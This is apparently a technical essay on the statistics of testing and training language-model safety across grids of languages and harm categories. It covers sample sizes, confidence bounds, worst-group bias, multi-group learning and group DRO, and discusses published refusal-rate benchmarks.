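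A single bad cell is even easier to miss in a large grid. If a model fails on every prompt in one of 1,035 equally sized cells and on no other prompts, its failure rate is 2.2% for that cell's language, 4.3% for its harm category and 0.1% overall.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem in fairness research in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, a population is half black and half white, and half of each race are men. A classifier accepts all black men and all white women, and no one else. It looks fair by race and by gender because it accepts 50% of each race and each gender, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. They found similar, less extreme violations after applying standard methods to real data.

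"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" proposes equal treatment only for subgroups that a limited class of rules can define from chosen attributes, such as race and gender together. The groups in a grid of languages and harm categories fit this description. The paper doesn't extend the proposal to every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. The same difficulty arises when every prompt is its own group.

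### How many prompts each cell needs

If a model fails on a share p of the prompts in a cell, the chance that n random prompts from the cell produce no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n. A developer who sees no failures in 300 prompts can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

That confidence applies to one cell chosen in advance. With 1,035 cells, around 50 such bounds could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the developer can divide the 5% risk of error equally among the cells, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. For a bound of 1%, n must then satisfy

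(1 − 0.01)^n ≤ 0.05 / 1,035.

The table gives the numbers of prompts for three partitions, assuming that the model never fails.

| Partition | Groups | Prompts per group | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 23 | 611 | 14,053 |
| Harm categories | 45 | 677 | 30,465 |
| Languages × harm categories | 1,035 | 989 | 1,023,615 |

When the number of groups rises from 23 to 1,035, the correction raises the number of prompts per group by about 60%, but most of the increase in total prompts comes from having 45 times as many groups. Adding a matching group of borderline harmless prompts for each group of harmful ones would raise the total to about 2.2 million.

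Even a model that fails on only one prompt in a million would have a 64% chance of at least one failure somewhere in the grid. Once a cell contains failures, the developer needs more prompts to show that the cell's failure rate is below 1%. Estimating a failure rate of around 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 prompts per cell, or 1.9 million in total, even without a correction for the number of cells.

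The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. A developer could make 990 prompts by writing each of 99 requests in ten ways, but a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. If the results for any two versions of a request have a correlation of 0.5, the 990 prompts provide about as much information as 180 independent ones.

Existing tests are much smaller. Aziz and colleagues used 572 harmful prompts per language, which would leave about 13 in each of 45 categories. With no failures in 13 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 21% for a single cell, or 53% if the bounds must hold for all 1,035 cells at once. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices, with ten languages, five harm categories and over 6,000 newly translated prompts. Spread evenly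 over the 50 cells, 6,000 prompts would be 120 per cell. With no failures, the upper bound would be 2.5% for a single cell, or 5.6% for all 50 at once.

### Why the worst cell looks worse than it is

Small cells also make the worst result misleading. Suppose that 20 groups all have a true failure rate of 10%, and a developer tests 50 prompts from each. The highest observed rate will average about 18.5% by chance alone. With 1,035 cells, 13 prompts in each, and the same true failure rate, the highest observed rate will average about 44%.

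A developer who relied on these results could spend money on data for a cell that doesn't need it. A finer partition would also make the gap between groups look wider, even if the model treated them all alike. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) reports this upward bias in common summaries of differences between groups and proposes a corrected estimator. The correction applies to the overall variation, so it doesn't identify which cells are bad.

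Testing in two stages can find cells with high failure rates. The developer first tests 30 prompts in each of the 1,035 cells, about 31,000 in total, and marks every cell with at least six failures. The developer then tests each marked cell on several hundred new prompts, because the first results make these cells look worse than they are. The first stage catches a cell more than 99% of the time if its true failure rate is 40%, but only 57% of the time if the rate is 20%. If every cell had a true rate of 5%, the first stage would mark only three or four by mistake. It does not show that the unmarked cells have failure rates below 1%.

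Some developers leave out cells that are too small. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance between groups, lets users set a minimum group size and limit the number of attributes to cross. It also gives a confidence interval for every result. These precautions are sensible, but *De-biasing "bias" measurement* warns that removing small groups can further exclude already marginalised people. In safety data, a minimum size could remove the languages with the least data, which are often the ones where models refuse least reliably.

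Another option is to estimate all the cells together. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) does this with regression. Its diabetes example shows the need, since almost half of the crossed groups have fewer than 25 members. In a simple additive regression, each cell's failure rate depends on one number for its language and one for its category. The whole grid then requires 67 numbers instead of 1,035, and the estimate for a cell with few prompts also uses data from other cells with the same language or category.

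However, an additive regression would predict a failure rate of 10% in all four cells of the English and Yoruba example. It would miss failures that depend on the combination of language and harm category, which crossing is meant to find. The developer can add a term for a particular combination, such as fraud in Yoruba, but has to estimate it mainly from the prompts in that cell.

### A benchmark with 14 prompts per language

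Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash responds to harmful requests in four West African languages. The 14 prompts in each language covered four categories: physical harm, toxicology, targeted violence, and requests presented as history or culture. The table gives the approximate refusal rates, the nearest whole number of refusals out of 14, and 95% confidence intervals for those numbers.

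| | Reported refusal rate | Nearest count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 13 | 66–100% |
| Yoruba | 55% | 8 | 29–82% |
| Igbo | 50% | 7 | 23–77% |
| Hausa | 40% | 6 | 18–71% |
| Igala | 35% | 5 | 13–65% |

The difference between English and Igala is probably too large to be due to chance. The order of the four West African languages is much less certain, since only three refusals separate Yoruba from Igala. Faruna explains this order by how much text exists in each language, but there are too few prompts to support that explanation.

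The design also makes the drop from English hard to interpret. The English prompts asked for harmful information directly, while those in the other languages used culturally familiar settings, such as a royal court or traditional medicine. Faruna did this to test whether the model responds to a request's intent, but the wording then changes along with the language. The program that counted refusals looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. It also treated answers of fewer than 20 words as likely refusals. Faruna acknowledges the program's weaknesses and recommends training a classifier on human labels in each language.

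Faruna reports that no harm category was more robust than the others across languages. If this were generally true, a developer could group by language alone. But 14 prompts over four categories gives an average of only 3.5 prompts for each combination of language and category. If the model refuses two of four prompts, the 95% interval for its refusal rate runs from 7% to 93%, so even a large difference between categories could go unnoticed. The paper doesn't give refusal rates by category.

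*LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) introduced a much larger test, M-ALERT, with 75,000 prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and did find differences. Some of the 40 models tested had weaknesses in particular languages, while others were consistently unsafe in certain categories across all five. These results don't directly contradict Faruna's, because the languages and models differ, but they make it risky to assume that categories don't matter.

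Faruna recommends at least 50 prompts per language and eight to ten categories for a benchmark meant for regular use. That would narrow the intervals for each language, but each cell would still have only five or six prompts.

### Training on many groups at once

The counts so far concern testing. In training, groups can share what the model learns, so the number of examples need not grow in proportion to the number of groups. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, studied how many examples a learner needs to come within ε of the best possible worst-group loss. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

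(d + k) / ε²

examples for k groups. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how varied the available classifiers are. It is the largest number of examples that they can label in every possible way.

Drawing an equal number of examples from every group in advance can take roughly dk/ε² examples. If d is 10,000 and k is 1,035 groups, dk is about 10 million, which is about 940 times d + k (11,035). The saving comes from deciding during training which groups to sample next. A developer with a fixed dataset can't do this, but one who pays for new prompts could order them in batches and spend more on the groups that remain difficult.

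The lower figure applies to an algorithm that returns a random mixture of classifiers and picks one for each prediction. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding a single classifier from the original class can take at least on the order of dk/ε² examples in some problems. Developers normally release one set of parameters, so they can't count on the lower figure. The theory is also limited to classifiers with two possible outputs, and d would be enormous for a large neural network. The formulas are therefore useful for comparing ways of collecting data, but not for calculating how many prompts a language model needs.

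A developer may also want to protect languages, categories and cells all at once. These groups overlap, since a Yoruba prompt about fraud belongs to one of each. Unlike group DRO, multi-group learning allows this and asks for a single predictor that does nearly as well on every group as the best model for that group. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, proved that this takes about (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, where d_H is the VC dimension of the models and d_G that of the groups. For every group, the resulting predictor satisfies

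(group's share of the data) × (excess loss in the group) ≤ ε.

The excess loss is measured against the best model for the group, as in the method for harm categories with disputed labels. The first factor makes the protection weak for small groups. If ε is 0.001 and all the cells are equally large, the guarantee allows an excess error of 2.3 percentage points in a language, 4.5 in a category, and more than 100 in a single cell, so it gives a single cell no protection.

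To limit the excess loss itself to ε in every group with at least a share γ of the data, the general method needs 1/γ² times as many examples. For one cell of the grid, that factor is over a million. Okoroafor reduces it to 1/γ, or 1,035, when each example belongs to only a few groups that a program can list. The grid meets this condition because each prompt belongs to four groups: the whole dataset, its language, its category and its cell. The number of examples needed then depends heavily on the size of the smallest group and hardly at all on the number of overlapping groups.

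Multicalibration applies a similar idea to predicted probabilities. Suppose a guard model gives each prompt in a set a 20% probability of being harmful. The model is calibrated if about 20% of those prompts are harmful, and multicalibrated if this also holds within every chosen group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) explains that correcting the probabilities separately for each group fails when groups overlap. For a Yoruba prompt about fraud, for instance, the correction for Yoruba could raise the probability while the correction for fraud lowers it.

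According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), multicalibration needs more data than ordinary calibration if the number of groups may increase as the target error ε shrinks. The number of examples then grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε², so halving the error takes eight times as many examples instead of four. With a fixed number of groups, the rate stays at 1/ε².

A guard model can be well calibrated in every cell without being useful. If 30% of the Yoruba prompts about fraud are harmful, the model could give each of them a score of 0.3. If it also gave every prompt in each other cell a score equal to the share of harmful prompts in that cell, it would be multicalibrated on the whole grid, but it could not tell a harmful prompt from a harmless one in the same cell.

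### Reporting the worst few groups

A developer who doesn't train on every cell can still report more than the average. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) used a model's lowest grade across seven hazard categories as its overall grade, to reduce the risk of overstating its safety. With small groups, chance makes the lowest grade too pessimistic, which is a safer error than overstating the model's safety.

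Averaging the worst few groups makes the result depend less on any single group. In the example of 20 groups with a true failure rate of 10%, the worst group's observed rate averages 18.5%, while the mean of the worst five averages about 15%, which is still too high.

*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of summary to compare reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were based on. The safety part of its benchmark has ten subtasks, including economic crime, self-harm and cybercrime. The table shows how much worse the reasoning models did under different summaries.

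| Summary of the safety subtasks | Deficit of the reasoning models (points) |
|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | 2.9 |
| Worst subtask | 11.3 |
| Mean of the worst three | 8.2 |
| Mean of the worst five | 6.5 |
| Three subtasks chosen in advance | 6.1 |

The deficit on the worst subtask is almost four times the average deficit. Chance can make the worst scores of both kinds of model look too bad, so it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the difference between them. The last row avoids this problem because experts chose its three subtasks for their importance without seeing any results, and the deficit in that row is still more than twice the average.

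The drawback of fixing the number of groups is that the worst three of ten subtasks cover far more of the data than the worst three of 1,035 cells. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) instead fixes a minimum size and measures the highest average loss over any subpopulation that is at least that large and can be defined by the chosen attributes. If the 1,035 cells were equal in size, a minimum of 5% would mean averaging over roughly the worst 52. A developer who can't settle on a minimum can instead find the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable.

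If the attributes used to define subpopulations include the entire prompt and the correct response, the worst subpopulation can consist mostly of the model's failures. Summarizing the model by its performance on that subpopulation then has the same weakness as treating every prompt as its own group.

### Coarse and fine groups in training

*STaR-DRO* directly compares coarse and fine groups in training, though on a medical task. Its models read messages between patients and clinicians, mark the relevant passages, and give each a broad code and a more specific sub-code. The training set had only 1,268 sentences. Some sub-codes were extremely rare, and the least common had two examples.

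The paper's method changes group DRO in ways that suit small groups. It keeps a running average of each group's loss and never lowers a group's weight below normal. If q is a group's share of the adversarial weight and G is the number of groups, the group's loss gets the multiplier

1 + (U − 1) · [max(0, (G · q − 1) / (G − 1))]^γ,

where U is the highest multiplier allowed and γ controls how quickly the multiplier rises. With nine groups and the default settings of U = 15 and γ = 0.75, a group with a quarter of the adversarial weight gets a multiplier of about 4.5. A group with one ninth or less keeps a multiplier of 1.

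The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with five partitions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Groups used in training | F1 for codes | F1 for sub-codes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 78.85 | 64.90 |
| 9 codes | 79.98 | 66.03 |
| 38 sub-codes | 79.14 | 66.12 |
| Number of labels in the example | 79.21 | 65.53 |
| Code × sub-code | 79.20 | 65.43 |
| Code × sub-code × number of labels | 78.82 | 65.38 |

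The nine broad groups gave the best score for codes and nearly the best for sub-codes. The finest partition lost all of the gain for codes and more than half of the gain for sub-codes. This fits the expectation that very small groups give unreliable weights. But the differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs.

The pattern also depended on how the method applied the weights. In the table, each label within an example could have a different weight. When the researchers gave each example a single weight, the finest partition scored slightly higher for codes than the nine broad groups (79.10 against 78.94). The scores are averages over the test set, so they don't show which partition best protected the worst group.

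The single-weight version also handles overlapping groups. An example in two groups counts as half an example in each, and its weight is the mean of the two groups' multipliers. A developer could use this rule to train on 23 language groups plus 45 category groups, or 68 groups instead of 1,035. Each group would have far more data, but in the English and Yoruba example all the groups would have the same loss, so the two bad cells would get no extra weight.
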